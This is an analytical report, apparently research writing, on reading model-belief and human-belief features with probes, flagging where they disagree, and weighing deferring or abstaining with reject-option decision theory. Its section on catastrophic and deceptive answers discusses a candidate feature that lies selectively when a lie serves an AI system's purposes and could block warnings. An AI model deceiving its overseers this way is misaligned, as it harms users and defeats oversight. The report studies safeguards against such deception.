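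Anthropic's Economic Index covers use at work in more detail. For its September 2025 report, the company matched a million Claude conversations to a US government list of the tasks that make up different jobs. Computing and mathematics accounted for 36% of the conversations, education for 12.4% and science for 7.2%. Programming is much more prominent than in the ChatGPT sample, which suggests that flag rates could differ a good deal between two general-purpose assistants.

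Neither study measures how many requests are frontier questions, because their categories describe a request's subject and purpose, not whether any human could answer it. A science request may be homework, a summary of a known method or a new research problem. The science figure still allows a rough check on the assumptions. If a quarter of the science tasks involved a question that experts could not answer, which seems a generous estimate, those tasks would make up 1.8% of Claude conversations. Research questions in mathematics and computing would add to that, but most requests in that category are ordinary programming.

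The share may also be rising, at least among researchers. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that 25% of mathematics preprints in August 2026 acknowledged using AI, up from 4% in April, and that 6% credited it with a substantial contribution to the research. These figures count papers rather than questions, and some of the rise could come from authors becoming more willing to mention AI. Even a small share can amount to many questions. Chatterji and colleagues counted about 18 billion ChatGPT messages a week in July 2025, so one frontier question per thousand messages would mean 18 million a week.

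### Estimated flag rates by setting

Combining these records requires sorting questions into routine and frontier ones before knowing which human beliefs are wrong. The estimates below therefore count a question as routine if people regard its answer as settled. A few of those answers will be wrong in ways nobody suspects. If a model may have the correct answer to such a question, it is strictly a frontier question, but a developer could not recognise it in advance, so its flags count towards the routine rate.

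The middle estimate for a general assistant assumes that 98% of questions are routine, with flags on 2% of them, and that 2% are frontier questions, with flags on 30%. The formula for mixed traffic then gives

0.98 × 2% + 0.02 × 30% = 1.96% + 0.60% = 2.56%

or about 2.6% overall. Under a quarter of these flags would be on frontier questions. The table compares this with lower and higher estimates, and with a research laboratory that asks mostly frontier questions. The first three columns of numbers are assumptions, and the last two follow from them. All the rates apply only to questions with a true-or-false answer and assume that the probes make no read-out errors.

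| Setting and case | Frontier share (assumed) | Flag rate on routine questions (assumed) | Flag rate on frontier questions (assumed) | Overall flag rate | Share of flags on frontier questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General assistant, low | 0.1% | 0.5% | 10% | 0.5% | 2% |
| General assistant, middle | 2% | 2% | 30% | 2.6% | 23% |
| General assistant, high | 5% | 6% | 60% | 8.7% | 34% |
| Research laboratory, low | 60% | 0.5% | 10% | 6.2% | 97% |
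| Research laboratory, middle | 80% | 2% | 30% | 24.4% | 98% |
| Research laboratory, high | 90% | 6% | 60% | 54.6% | 99% |

*Routine questions.* The high figure of 6% is close to the MMLU error rate. It would apply if almost every flawed exam question reflected a false human belief that the model did not share, and the model made no mistakes of its own. The middle figure of 2% would apply if informed humans and the model were each wrong on 1.5% of routine questions, including 0.5% where both made the same mistake. That seems reasonable for a strong model answering everyday questions, but there is no record to confirm it. The low figure would apply if the model shared most human mistakes and added few of its own.

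*Frontier questions.* The middle figure of 30% is close to the share of answers that FutureHouse found the literature contradicted, and lies between the organisers' 18% and Epoch's 42%. These audits concern hard questions that experts thought they had answered. On a problem with no accepted answer, the flag rate depends on how often the model has a confident answer of its own. A weak model could almost never have one, while a very strong model, or one that is confident without good reason, could have one most of the time.

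On the Leipzig questions, the number of flags would have depended on the model. In September 2026, Stump and colleagues gave all 100 questions to seven newer models, two of which they also ran in a slower "Pro" mode. The best runs matched the experts' answers on 91 questions, so comparing the two sets of answers would have raised at most 9 flags. Claude Opus 5 matched 75, so it would have raised at most 25. Gemini 3.8 Flash matched only 41 but left another 41 unanswered, so at most 18 of its answers contradicted the experts'. By then the authors had corrected the errors they knew of, so most of the remaining disagreements were probably the models' mistakes. These results are consistent with a flag rate between 10% and 30% on research-level questions with known answers, but the rate on unsolved questions remains unknown.

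For a general assistant, the flag rate on routine questions affects the overall flag rate most. Raising it from 2% to 3% in the middle case would increase the overall rate by about one percentage point, while doubling the share of frontier questions would add 0.56 points. Frontier questions would account for half of the flags once they made up about 6% of traffic. In the laboratory, routine questions hardly affect the overall rate, which is roughly the frontier share multiplied by the frontier flag rate.

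Even a research laboratory might ask fewer frontier questions than assumed in the table, because researchers also look up definitions, fix code and check standard calculations. In Leipzig, 39 of the mathematicians held 483 conversations with AI models while writing their questions, under rules against posing open problems. If 20% of a laboratory's questions were frontier questions, its overall flag rate in the middle case would be 7.6%, and about 79% of the flags would still be on frontier questions.

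Probe errors would bring the flag rates in the two settings closer together. If each probe independently misread 5% of questions, the middle rate for a general assistant would appear as 11.6% instead of 2.6%, and the rate for the laboratory as 29.3% instead of 24.4%. Most of the assistant's flags would then be due to probe errors, but most of the laboratory's would still mark real differences between what the model believes and what informed people believe.

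## What abstaining on flagged questions gains and loses

If the probes read a model-belief feature and a human-belief feature perfectly, deferring on disagreement gives the human answer to every question. With *m* for the model's belief about a yes-or-no question and *h* for the human belief,

final answer = *m* if *m* = *h*, and *h* if *m* ≠ *h*

which is *h* in both cases. A more knowledgeable model changes which questions raise a flag, but it doesn't change any final answer.

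If the developer has the system abstain on flagged questions instead, it never answers a question that only the model gets right, because the model's belief differs from the human one and the question is flagged. Even a model that made no mistakes would answer only the questions that humans already get right.

Adding candidates doesn't help, because any answer that all the candidates share must be the human answer as long as the human-belief feature is on the list. This no longer holds if the developer can recognise the human-belief feature and remove it. In the earlier example with three candidates, the model's belief and "what a misaligned AI system would say" differed on 300 of 10,000 questions, and the model and humans agreed on 200 of those. With only these two candidates left, at most 100 of the 800 questions on which only the model was right would be flagged. The developer would get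 at least 700 correct answers that humans lack, without needing to know which remaining candidate was which.

Because the probes are imperfect, deferring also occasionally gives an answer other than the human one. If each probe independently misreads 5% of the 10,000 questions, this happens on about 68 of them. On 45, the human-belief probe misreads the question and so matches the model. On the other 23, both probes reverse an answer that humans and the model share. The effects on accuracy nearly cancel out, and it stays at about 90%.

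### Performance gap recovered

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, introduced a measure of how much of a strong model's knowledge a weaker supervisor can bring out. They worked at OpenAI and used a small language model in place of the human supervisor. First they trained the small model on correct labels and recorded its accuracy, the weak performance. Then they trained a large model on the small model's labels, mistakes included, which gave the weak-to-strong performance. Finally they trained the large model on correct labels to find its ceiling. The performance gap recovered (PGR) is

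PGR = (weak-to-strong − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

It is 0 if the large model does no better than its supervisor and 1 if it does as well as it would have with correct labels.

The same formula can score a policy for answering questions. In the example of 10,000 questions, humans are right on 90.0% and the model on 96.5%, a gap of 6.5 percentage points. Deferring gives the human answers, so it recovers none of the gap ((90.0 − 90.0) / 6.5 = 0). Using the model-belief feature everywhere recovers all of it. Tossing a coin on every flagged question would recover half, because it would get about 475 of the 950 flagged questions right, compared with 150 for humans.

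Abstaining has no single natural PGR, because the value depends on how unanswered questions are scored. If they count as failures, the policy scores 88.5% and its PGR is −0.23. If they are excluded, it scores 97.8% and its PGR is 1.2, which would mean it had recovered more than everything the model knows.

A PGR of zero is poor compared with what training can achieve. In OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), Burns and colleagues trained GPT-4 on labels from a model at about the level of GPT-2, and it typically recovered about half of the gap on standard language tasks. This rose to nearly 80% when they added a training term that mixes the small model's label with the large model's own answer, rounded to a firm yes or no. If the small model gives yes a 30% chance and the large model's answer rounds to yes, an equal mix gives a target of 65%, so training pushes the large model towards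 its own answer. The paper also reports that the large model gave correct answers even on hard problems where the small model had failed, and abstaining on disagreement gives up those answers.

Some later methods do roughly the reverse of deferring. Lang, Huang and Li (2025), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, trained a large model to estimate the probability that it knew the answer to a question. When the estimate was above 0.8, they trained the model on its own answer. Otherwise they used the supervisor's label, adjusted towards the labels of similar questions. The table gives their results with a supervisor of 1.8 billion parameters and a student of 14 billion.

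| Dataset | Supervisor's accuracy | Student, supervisor's labels throughout | Student, selective labels | Student, correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | 83.8% | 88.1% (PGR 0.45) | 90.6% (PGR 0.71) | 93.4% |
| BoolQ | 78.9% | 80.9% (PGR 0.18) | 83.4% (PGR 0.41) | 89.9% |
| CosmosQA | 79.1% | 81.4% (PGR 0.21) | 83.9% (PGR 0.45) | 89.7% |

Letting a model overrule its supervisor can also reduce accuracy. When Lang and colleagues used the much weaker GPT-2 as supervisor, three of the rival methods they tested left the student less accurate on BoolQ than GPT-2. Their own method still helped, but it needed other datasets with correct answers to teach the model to recognize when it knew an answer. They found that this ability carried over to new tasks and harder questions, but it is much less clear whether it would carry over to questions that no human can answer.

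### Dropping disagreements in training

A developer can still get a PGR above zero while discarding disagreements, if they are discarded when training a model rather than when using it. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 search for better training methods. One method used contrast-consistent search (CCS) to find a truth direction in the student and compared it with the weak teacher's labels. Where the two disagreed, the method gave the example very little weight, because at least one of them had to be wrong. The student trained this way reached a PGR of 0.93.

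Training a student only on questions where both sources agree is close to applying the abstaining policy to training examples. The student still answers every new question, including those its teacher would get wrong. If a model abstains at answer time, there is no later stage in which it could use what it has learned, so the withheld answer is lost.

The figure of 0.93 deserves some caution. Dropping disagreements can't be credited with the whole result, because the method had several other parts, including a second stage of training and a combination of 16 trained models. The Claude agents could also submit as many attempts for scoring as they liked. Their best method reached a PGR of 0.97, compared with 0.23 for two researchers who spent seven days adjusting earlier methods. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method then scored 0.94 on mathematics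 and 0.47 on coding, but that the method the researchers tried on Claude Sonnet 4 with production training brought no statistically significant improvement.

All these experiments may also be easier than the problem they are meant to model. Burns and colleagues point out that future models will probably be very good at predicting what humans think and say, whereas their large models were never trained to imitate small ones. A model supervised by humans might therefore learn to imitate its supervisors more readily than GPT-4 learned to imitate GPT-2. In that case ordinary training could also have a PGR near zero, and abstaining would lose less relative to it.

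### What deferring and abstaining still provide

Even with a PGR of zero, a developer gets human-quality answers without asking humans most of the questions. In the example, the candidates agree on 9,050 questions. If an expert needed ten minutes per question, answering all 10,000 would take about 1,670 hours, while answering the 950 flagged ones would take 158. The developer can rely on the shared answers without knowing which feature follows human belief, though knowing would also save the 158 hours, because the developer could then read that feature on every question.

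The flags also give the developer a list of questions on which the model and humans differ. Humans are wrong on 10% of all the questions but on 84% of the flagged ones, so reviewing the 950 flagged questions could uncover 800 of the 1,000 human mistakes. The review would uncover fewer if no one could check some of the answers.

The main attraction of both policies, though, is that they protect against choosing the wrong candidate. Canavan and colleagues warn that where nobody has correct labels, an unsupervised method's failure may go unnoticed until it becomes catastrophic. A developer who picks a single candidate, and the wrong one, may see nothing unusual for a long time. With two candidates, any disagreement between them is flagged, although a mistake they share is not.

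### Comparing the policies on 10,000 questions

| Policy | Right | Wrong | Unanswered | Accuracy on answered questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust humans, or defer to them on flagged questions | 9,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 90.0% |
| Trust the model | 9,650 | 350 | 0 | 96.5% |
| Abstain on flagged questions | 8,850 | 200 | 950 | 97.8% |

Abstaining on flagged questions avoids 150 errors but loses 800 correct answers compared with trusting the model. It does not prevent the 200 errors that humans and the model share.

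Accuracy rises from 96.5% to 97.8% because the abstaining system leaves out a harder set of questions, on which the model is right 84% of the time. The answers themselves don't improve. On the 9,050 questions the system answers, it gives the same answers as the model and the humans, and all three are right 97.8% of the time.

*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves that when models predict quantities, a strong model can outperform its weak teacher by at least as much as the two disagree. The proof depends on particular assumptions and a particular measure of error, and the bound doesn't carry over to counts of right and wrong answers. In the example, the model and humans disagree on 9.5% of questions, but the model is ahead by only 6.5 percentage points because it is wrong in some of the disagreements.

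### When to answer and when to abstain

Whether 800 lost answers are a fair price for 150 avoided errors depends on how much harm an error does. Let a true answer be worth *v*, let a false one cost *L*, and let giving no answer cost *c*. If an answer has probability *p* of being right, giving it is worth *pv* − (1 − *p*)*L* on average, while withholding it is worth −*c*. Answering is better when

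*pv* − (1 − *p*)*L* > −*c*

Collecting the terms in *p* gives *p*(*v* + *L*) > *L* − *c*, so the system should answer only if

*p* > (*L* − *c*) / (*v* + *L*)

This is a version of Chow's reject rule. Chow (1957) studied machines that read printed characters, and gave separate weights to errors, rejections and correct recognitions to find the best system. Many later treatments set *v* to zero and *L* to one, which simplifies the threshold to 1 − *c*. If *c*, the penalty for abstaining, is 0.2, the system answers only when it is more than 80% sure. As *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out, it doesn't matter whether the probability is 88% or 96%, because both are above the threshold. A developer therefore only needs to know whether the probability for each question is above the threshold.

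On the flagged questions in the example, the model is right with probability 800/950, or 84.2%. If abstaining carries no penalty, it is better than trusting the model when 150*L* exceeds 800*v*, that is, when *L* is more than about 5.3 times *v*.

This assumes that the developer has correctly identified the model-belief feature. Suppose instead that the developer is only 90% sure, and that the other candidate is the human-belief feature. The chance that the chosen candidate is right on a flagged question is then

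0.9 × 84.2% + 0.1 × 15.8% = 77.4%

and abstaining is better once *L* is about 3.4 times *v*. The next table shows how the break-even point falls as the developer becomes less certain.

| Confidence in the chosen candidate | Chance it is right on a flagged question | Abstaining pays once *L*/*v* exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 84.2% | 5.3 |
| 90% | 77.4% | 3.4 |
| 75% | 67.1% | 2.0 |
| 50% | 50.0% | 1.0 |

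These averages don't show one risk, which arises because the developer either has the right feature or doesn't. At 90% confidence, the system has a one in ten chance of answering 800 of the 950 flagged questions incorrectly. Someone who particularly wants to avoid that outcome should abstain at a lower ratio than the table indicates.

Even 90% confidence may be optimistic with current methods. Many of the methods that Canavan and colleagues tested were overconfident on questions without answers. If the human-belief probe were as overconfident on such questions, Burns's test for telling the candidates apart would fail.

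### A middle range of stakes

On questions that raise no flag, the answer is right with probability 97.8%, so by the same decision rule, giving it is worthwhile only if *L* is less than 8,850/200, or about 44, times *v*. Abstaining on disagreement is therefore the best of these simple policies when the loss from a false answer is between about 5 and 44 times the value of a true one. Below that range, it is better to trust the model on every question. Above it, agreement between the candidates does not justify giving an answer unless the developer has some further reason to trust it.

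The following table gives the total value of each policy in units of *v*, with *c* at zero.

| Policy | *L* = *v* | *L* = 10*v* | *L* = 50*v* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust humans, or defer | 8,000 | −1,000 | −41,000 |
| Trust the model | 9,300 | 6,150 | −7,850 |
| Abstain on flagged questions | 8,650 | 6,850 | −1,150 |
| Answer nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Deferring comes last among the policies that give answers, because it gives 800 wrong answers to flagged questions. It looks better only if a human's mistake is less harmful than a machine's, perhaps because people would have made the same mistake anyway.

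Withholding more answers also brings diminishing returns. Abstaining on the flagged questions removes one error for every 6.3 questions withheld, but abstaining on the rest would remove only one for every 45. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) describes Chow's 1970 finding that when a system rejects its least certain cases first, the early rejections remove the most errors. If errors removed are plotted against cases rejected, the slope of the curve at any point equals the rejection threshold.

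However, a disagreement flag is a crude way to find the least certain cases. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) distinguishes ambiguity rejection, where the right label is unclear, from novelty rejection, where the system has seen little or nothing similar in training. A flag can be raised when neither applies. OpenAI's model had a proof that Erdős's unit distance conjecture was false, so its answer was about as certain as an answer can be, but a flag would have been raised because people believed the conjecture. A developer who had identified the model-belief feature would probably do better to have the system abstain when the model itself was uncertain, provided that its confidence was reliable.

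That condition is hard to meet. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off when the probabilities it uses contain errors, and proposed different thresholds for different classes of data. The developer could similarly use one threshold for routine questions, where there are records of how often the model is right, and a stricter one for frontier questions, where there are none. The 84.2% in the example is an average over invented numbers, and a real system might be right on most flagged arithmetic questions but few flagged biology questions.

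### A research lead and an irreversible action

Suppose a mathematician asks whether to look for a proof of a conjecture or for a counterexample. A true answer might save a year, and a false one might waste three weeks. With *v* at 52 weeks, *L* at 3 and *c* at zero, the threshold is 3/55, or about 5%. The 84% chance on flagged questions is far above this, so the system should answer. It should answer even if the developer had no idea which candidate was the model's belief, because a 50% chance is also far above the threshold.

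The calculation is very different for a public health agency deciding whether to release mosquitoes with an engineered gene that would spread through the wild population. Nobody could recall the mosquitoes once they were released. If a wrong "yes, it is safe" would do a thousand times as much harm as a right one would do good, the threshold is 1,000/1,001, or 99.9%. Waiting also does harm, since people go on catching the disease. If that harm is ten times the benefit of a right answer, perhaps because better evidence would take many years, the threshold falls to 990/1,001, or 98.9%. A flagged answer is far below even this lower threshold, and the average unflagged answer, at 97.8%, is below it too. The agency would need evidence from outside the model in either case.

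*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) gives the severe consequences of mistakes as the reason for letting a system abstain when it is likely to be wrong. That reason applies well to the mosquito case but not to the mathematician's, though the same flag could fire on both questions.

Both calculations assume that people wait when they get no answer. That is plausible for a confidence-gap flag, because people know that they don't know the answer. With a contradiction flag, people already have a firm opinion and may act on it if the system abstains. In the example, they would then be right on 16% of the flagged questions and wrong on 84%. The cost of abstaining becomes *c* = 0.842*L* − 0.158*v*, and the threshold for answering falls to 15.8%, which is the humans' chance of being right. The threshold no longer depends on *L*, because people face the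 loss whether or not the system answers.

If the agency had already been confident that its mosquitoes were safe, a system that simply gave no answer would not have helped. A visible flag might at least have made the agency pause. Abstaining on contradictions therefore makes most sense where users won't act without an answer, or where they see that the system has withheld one and take this as a reason for doubt.

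### The competitiveness problem

Burns raised the main objection to policies of this kind when he proposed his plan in 2022. He was discussing the simplest way to make a model truthful, which is to train it to write what human evaluators believe. He wrote that such a model has a competitiveness problem if it makes only claims that humans can assess, but that if it goes beyond those, evaluators' mistakes may lead it to make false claims. Abstaining on disagreement accepts the competitiveness problem to avoid the false claims.

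How much abstaining loses depends on the customer. Under the middle assumptions for a general assistant, about 2.6% of questions with a true-or-false answer are flagged, and few users would leave because the assistant abstained on those. In a research laboratory, about 24% are flagged, almost all of them frontier questions. The remaining answers are ones the researchers already believed, so the laboratory has little reason to pay for them. It would find the same model far more useful from a rival that sold it without the restriction.

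Lost usefulness affects safety as well as sales. If the cautious system is much less useful, customers will switch to a less cautious one and lose the protection. A developer under commercial pressure might also turn the policy off for its most demanding users, who ask most of the questions that need it.

A limit on abstentions could reduce the conflict. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) describes a method that minimises the loss from errors while keeping the share of cases it abstains on below a fixed ceiling. The laboratory's developer might allow abstentions on 5% of questions and use them for the flagged questions with the highest stakes, answering the other flagged questions with a warning. This requires a way to judge a question's stakes before answering it, which looks easier than judging whether the answer is true.

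Competition can also favor caution. A drug company that acts on a false answer loses its own money, so it may prefer a system that withholds doubtful answers. This incentive fails when the harm falls on other people, as it would with the mosquitoes. The buyer's *L* is then smaller than society's, so a buyer acting in its own interest would want answers that the system ought to withhold.

### Catastrophic and deceptive answers

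The analysis so far assumes that errors are spread over the questions without regard to how much harm they do. The expected loss is the sum, over all questions, of the chance of a false answer times the harm that answer would do. Multiplying the average error rate by the average harm and the number of questions gives the same total only if the chance of error and the harm are uncorrelated across questions.

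They would be closely related if the developer had picked "what a misaligned AI system would say" by mistake. That candidate could give true answers to almost every question and false ones where a lie would serve the AI system's purposes. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the developer has chosen it, and that one of its lies would do 100,000 times as much harm as a true answer does good. That lie would add an expected loss of 1,000*v*. When each ordinary error loses *v*, trusting the model is worth only 650*v* more than abstaining across the whole example, so the one lie outweighs that advantage. It would change the measured accuracy by a hundredth of a percentage point.

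For this reason, a high score on past questions is weak evidence for answering when the stakes are extreme. Burns and colleagues argue similarly that aligning superhuman models in high-stakes settings will take a very high degree of trust in their methods, and that strong benchmark performance alone cannot provide it. They say researchers will also need to understand when and why the methods work.

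Unlike averaging, abstaining guarantees that every answer the system gives is one that informed humans would have given, provided the probes are accurate and the human-belief feature is on the list. A deceptive candidate can block a true answer by disagreeing with it, but it cannot introduce a falsehood that people did not already believe. This guarantee holds for any size of *L* and any pattern of deception by the candidate.

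A deceptive candidate could still do harm by blocking answers. It might disagree with the other candidates on the question whose true answer would have warned users, and the system would then abstain. Showing users the flag, even without the answer, removes much of this danger. The guarantee also fails if the human-belief feature is missing from the list. A developer who removes it to recover the model's extra knowledge, as in the example with 700 answers, relies entirely on the model-belief feature to detect the lies.

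How much this argument matters depends on how likely a deceptive candidate is, and current experiments provide little evidence about that. Canavan and colleagues did not study AI systems that might deliberately interfere with attempts to read what they know. Even a small probability of deception makes the argument strong for actions that could cause a catastrophe, but it makes almost no difference for the mathematician, who would lose at most three weeks to a lie.

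## Which flagged answers can be recovered by checking

In the example of 10,000 questions, a system that abstained on every flag withheld 800 correct answers. The developer can release some of these later, even though the candidates disagreed, because people can confirm them without relying on the model. For those answers, abstaining only adds a delay and the work of checking. The table orders flagged questions by the kind of check that would settle them.

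| Kind of check | Example of a flagged question | What settles it | What abstaining still costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | Does a conjecture about prime numbers hold? | Software that verifies every step | Hours or days, once someone has a proof |
| Experiment | Does this enzyme cut this molecule? | A laboratory | Weeks to years, plus the price of the work |
| Waiting for the outcome | Will this bridge design crack within ten years? | The event itself | The advance warning |
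| Long expert work | Is this 100-page argument sound? | Specialists | Months or years of their time |
| No known check | Would a war have broken out if a treaty had failed? | Nothing | The answer |

Several results from 2026 show how well these checks work on answers from AI systems, but none of them used a disagreement flag. People chose most of the problems because they were known to be open, whereas a flag would also pick out questions that people wrongly considered settled.

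### Formal proof

Mathematics has the most reliable check, because software can verify a proof written in Lean. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) is a benchmark of 68 conjectures that Paul Erdős posed or studied and that were still open in August 2026. Thomas Bloom chose them from 652 open problems for their difficulty and interest. He included only problems whose solution, if found by a person, would merit a paper in a high-level journal.

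A model has to prove each conjecture or its negation in Lean. A program called Comparator then compiles the model's submission and Epoch's statement of the conjecture, each in isolation. Comparator accepts a submission only if it proves exactly the same statement, uses no assumptions outside a permitted list, and passes verification by Lean's kernel, the core program that checks each step. Without these conditions, a model could prove an easier statement or assume what it was supposed to prove.

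*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026), the paper that accompanies the benchmark of the same name, reports results for five AI systems given a budget of $300 per problem. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, or 3%. By 29 October, Epoch AI listed 17 as solved, with or without AI. Many of the solutions came from a single release by OpenAI, which was not bound by that budget. A developer who in August had classed all 68 as beyond checking would have been wrong about a quarter of them within three months.

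SiliconANGLE (2026), writing about ten earlier results from OpenAI, points out that even with a Lean certificate, a mathematician has to confirm that the formal statement matches the open problem and judge whether the result matters. Epoch took 50 of its 68 statements from an existing library. Software translated the rest into Lean, and Bloom reviewed each one. Flagged questions would need the same step, because a probe's input is in ordinary language. If the translation were wrong, the check would confirm the answer to a different question.

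The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge produced with Claude has since passed this step. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes a joint announcement in which two Lean organisations certify the theorem's statement and its proof. They ran several independent checkers on an inert export of the proof, so that malicious code in the original files could not interfere. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two tools also confirmed that the theorem matched the version of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026).

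The certificate covers the classical hypothesis, while Alpöge also claims a more general version. In December the Clay Mathematics Institute had not decided whether to award its million-dollar prize. Its rules require an eligible publication, a wait of at least two years, and general acceptance by mathematicians.

This case would probably not have raised a contradiction flag, since most mathematicians already expected the hypothesis to be true but had no proof. If a developer suppressed the model's response whenever a flag fired, people would lose the proof along with the answer. It would be better to withhold the bare yes or no but let the model submit an argument to a checker. This can save a lot of time. Until recently, some forecasters did not expect the problem to be solved until 2035, according to Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*.

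### Long expert work

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released more than 700 manuscripts by AI agents running on an unreleased model. The company had posed about 4,000 problems and claimed solutions to at least 372. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reports that only 127 of these came with code that a computer could check. Software can therefore confirm about a third of the claimed solutions now, provided the formal statements are right. People will have to check the other 245 or so by reading them, unless someone translates them into Lean.

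Those unformalized solutions may contain errors. *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) reports that OpenAI released 722 manuscripts and then withdrew three, all from the group without Lean proofs. The number with errors could be higher, since mathematicians had hardly begun to read the rest. The article also reports that the prompt told the agents to present a full solution even if the problem was open. That instruction could lead a model to write an argument that looks complete even when it isn't, so a confident manuscript is weak evidence that the answer is right.

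Many of the papers are over 100 pages long, and the Hindustan Times expects mathematicians to need years to establish exactly what the agents achieved. OpenAI published the agents' reasoning for only ten problems. Some mathematicians may also refuse to help. TechRadar's *Has OpenAI started the 'mathpocalypse'?* reports that a group called the Association for Human Mathematics urged colleagues to treat the release with scepticism and to stop working with OpenAI. If nobody qualified is willing to read an argument, its answer remains unconfirmed, even though it could be checked in principle.

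Experts who agree to check an answer may be influenced by it. *Unanimously Wrong* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026) cites a randomized trial in which erroneous suggestions from a language model lowered physicians' diagnostic accuracy by 14 percentage points. The physicians had training in AI literacy and were free not to consult the model. A developer could reduce this problem by showing the expert both candidates' answers without saying which candidate gave which, or by asking for the expert's view before showing either answer.

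A literature search is sometimes enough to check a flagged answer. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president of science, claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved Erdős problems, but the model had found solutions that mathematicians had already published. Bloom's website listed the problems as open because he did not know of those papers. If a model withheld such an answer, the user would lose only the time and effort needed to find the paper another way. A developer who sent every flagged answer straight to specialists would waste the specialists' time.

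### Experiments and outcomes

Outside mathematics, it can be hard to tell even whether a model had information that people lacked. In September 2026, Reuters reported Anthropic's claim that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. According to The New York Times, a Copenhagen group said it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude. How much Claude contributed is still disputed.

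The dispute matters for flags because an experiment can show that an enzyme works without showing who predicted this. If the Copenhagen group already had the answer, then informed people already believed it, and the two candidates might have agreed. A developer could count such a case as a recovered answer only with a record of the model's reading from before the researchers shared their results, and a later experiment that could have contradicted that reading.

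A laboratory result is also less final than a proof, because it may not hold in another laboratory or the conditions may differ from those in the original question. Still, if the experiment is reliable and the stakes are moderate, one experiment can raise a flagged answer's chance of being right from 84% to well above the threshold for acting on it.

Waiting for the outcome recovers less. Suppose a model-belief feature indicates that a bridge design will crack within ten years, and engineers disagree. The system abstains, the engineers build the bridge, and eight years later it cracks. The developer now has a correct label, which may help with later questions, but the people who needed the warning did not get it. Similarly, researchers can test the mosquitoes in cages, but they can't observe what happens in the wild without the release that the agency is trying to decide on.

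### Sorting flagged questions by confidence

For questions that nobody can check soon, a developer might release the answers the model seems most certain about. This would recover some of the loss without outside evidence, but only if the model's confidence reflects knowledge.

The mixture of school mathematics and political value judgements that Canavan and colleagues gave to Llama 3.1 70B tests this directly. To measure whether a method was more confident about the maths than about the value judgements, they used a quantity called relative confidence:

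relative confidence = ½Var(*G*) / [½Var(*G*) + ½Var(*P*) + ¼(*μ*_G − *μ*_P)²]

*G* is the set of maths scores, *P* is the set of scores on the political claims, and *μ*_G and *μ*_P are their averages. The result would be 100% if every political score equalled the average maths score, and 50% if the two sets of scores had identical distributions.

Every unsupervised method had a relative confidence below 60%, and so did every easy-to-hard method, which trains on easy labelled questions and is meant to generalize to harder ones. Some of these methods separated right from wrong maths solutions with an AUC above 0.8. When the maths and political scores have the same average, a relative confidence of 60% means that the standard deviation of the maths scores is only about 1.2 times that of the political scores. A developer who released the most confident answers would then release many answers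 to political questions that have no right answer.

The test may exaggerate the problem. Canavan and colleagues acknowledge that the mixture is unrealistic, and that some methods told the two kinds of question apart by their source. CCS was one of these methods. Separating the sources widens the gap between the averages, which lowers the measure even if the method isn't especially confident about the political claims. But flagged questions in real use would differ from one another less obviously, which could make the answerable ones harder to recognise.

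The evidence that confidence can separate right answers from wrong ones is better when every question has an answer. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) studied a small model that runs its layers four times for each piece of text. A probe read the model's activations as it worked through synthetic logic puzzles, up to the line where it gave its final answer. When the system kept the 70% of answers that ranked highest, 92.6% were correct. Ranking by surface features alone, such as the length of the answer and the probability of its words, gave 88.4%. On the 614 test answers, that is about 32 errors among the accepted answers instead of 50.

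The improvement depends on what else the developer can measure. Kirin also trained a probe on only the first 48 tokens of the model's reasoning, before it had stated an answer. This probe added nothing measurable to a baseline that used the agreement among four finished answers, their length and confidence, and some facts about the question. The early probe may also be partly detecting difficulty, because word probabilities and simple facts about a puzzle predicted success about as well across questions. Flagged questions tend to be hard, so difficulty may vary less among them and be less useful for predicting success.

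Agreement among repeated answers can also be a poor guide to which answers are right. Wang and colleagues studied a medical system in which a language model answers each multiple-choice question eight times. If the answers differ, the system retrieves medical documents and tries again, stopping when all eight agree or after eight rounds. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, the final level of agreement separated right from wrong answers with an AUC of 0.512, barely better than guessing. A score based on how the consensus formed, including how often the leading answer changed and how long minority answers persisted, had an AUC of 0.696.

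Final agreement is a weaker signal here than agreement in general because the system stops when the answers agree. The final vote is unanimous on every question that reaches consensus, so it cannot separate right answers from wrong ones among those questions. Agreement in the first round alone gave 0.677, nearly as good as the full record, which suggests measuring agreement before the answers can influence one another. The same precaution makes sense for truth features. A developer could read both candidates early in the model's reasoning as well as at the end, although it is not known whether this would improve the sorting of flags.

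Even when all the answers agree early, they can share the same error. All eight answers agreed in the first round on 746 of the MedQA questions, and 100 of those unanimous answers were wrong. On a harder set of expert-level questions, 79% of the unanimous answers were wrong.

Wang and colleagues tried to expose these errors by retrieving documents that argued against the consensus and asking the model again. With a neutral instruction, the majority answer changed on 12.0% of the MedQA questions where it had been wrong and on 3.6% of those where it had been right. Right answers were much more common, so the challenge would change about 12 wrong answers and 23 right ones. If the system abstained on all 35, the error rate on the remaining unanimous answers would fall only from 13.4% to 12.4%.

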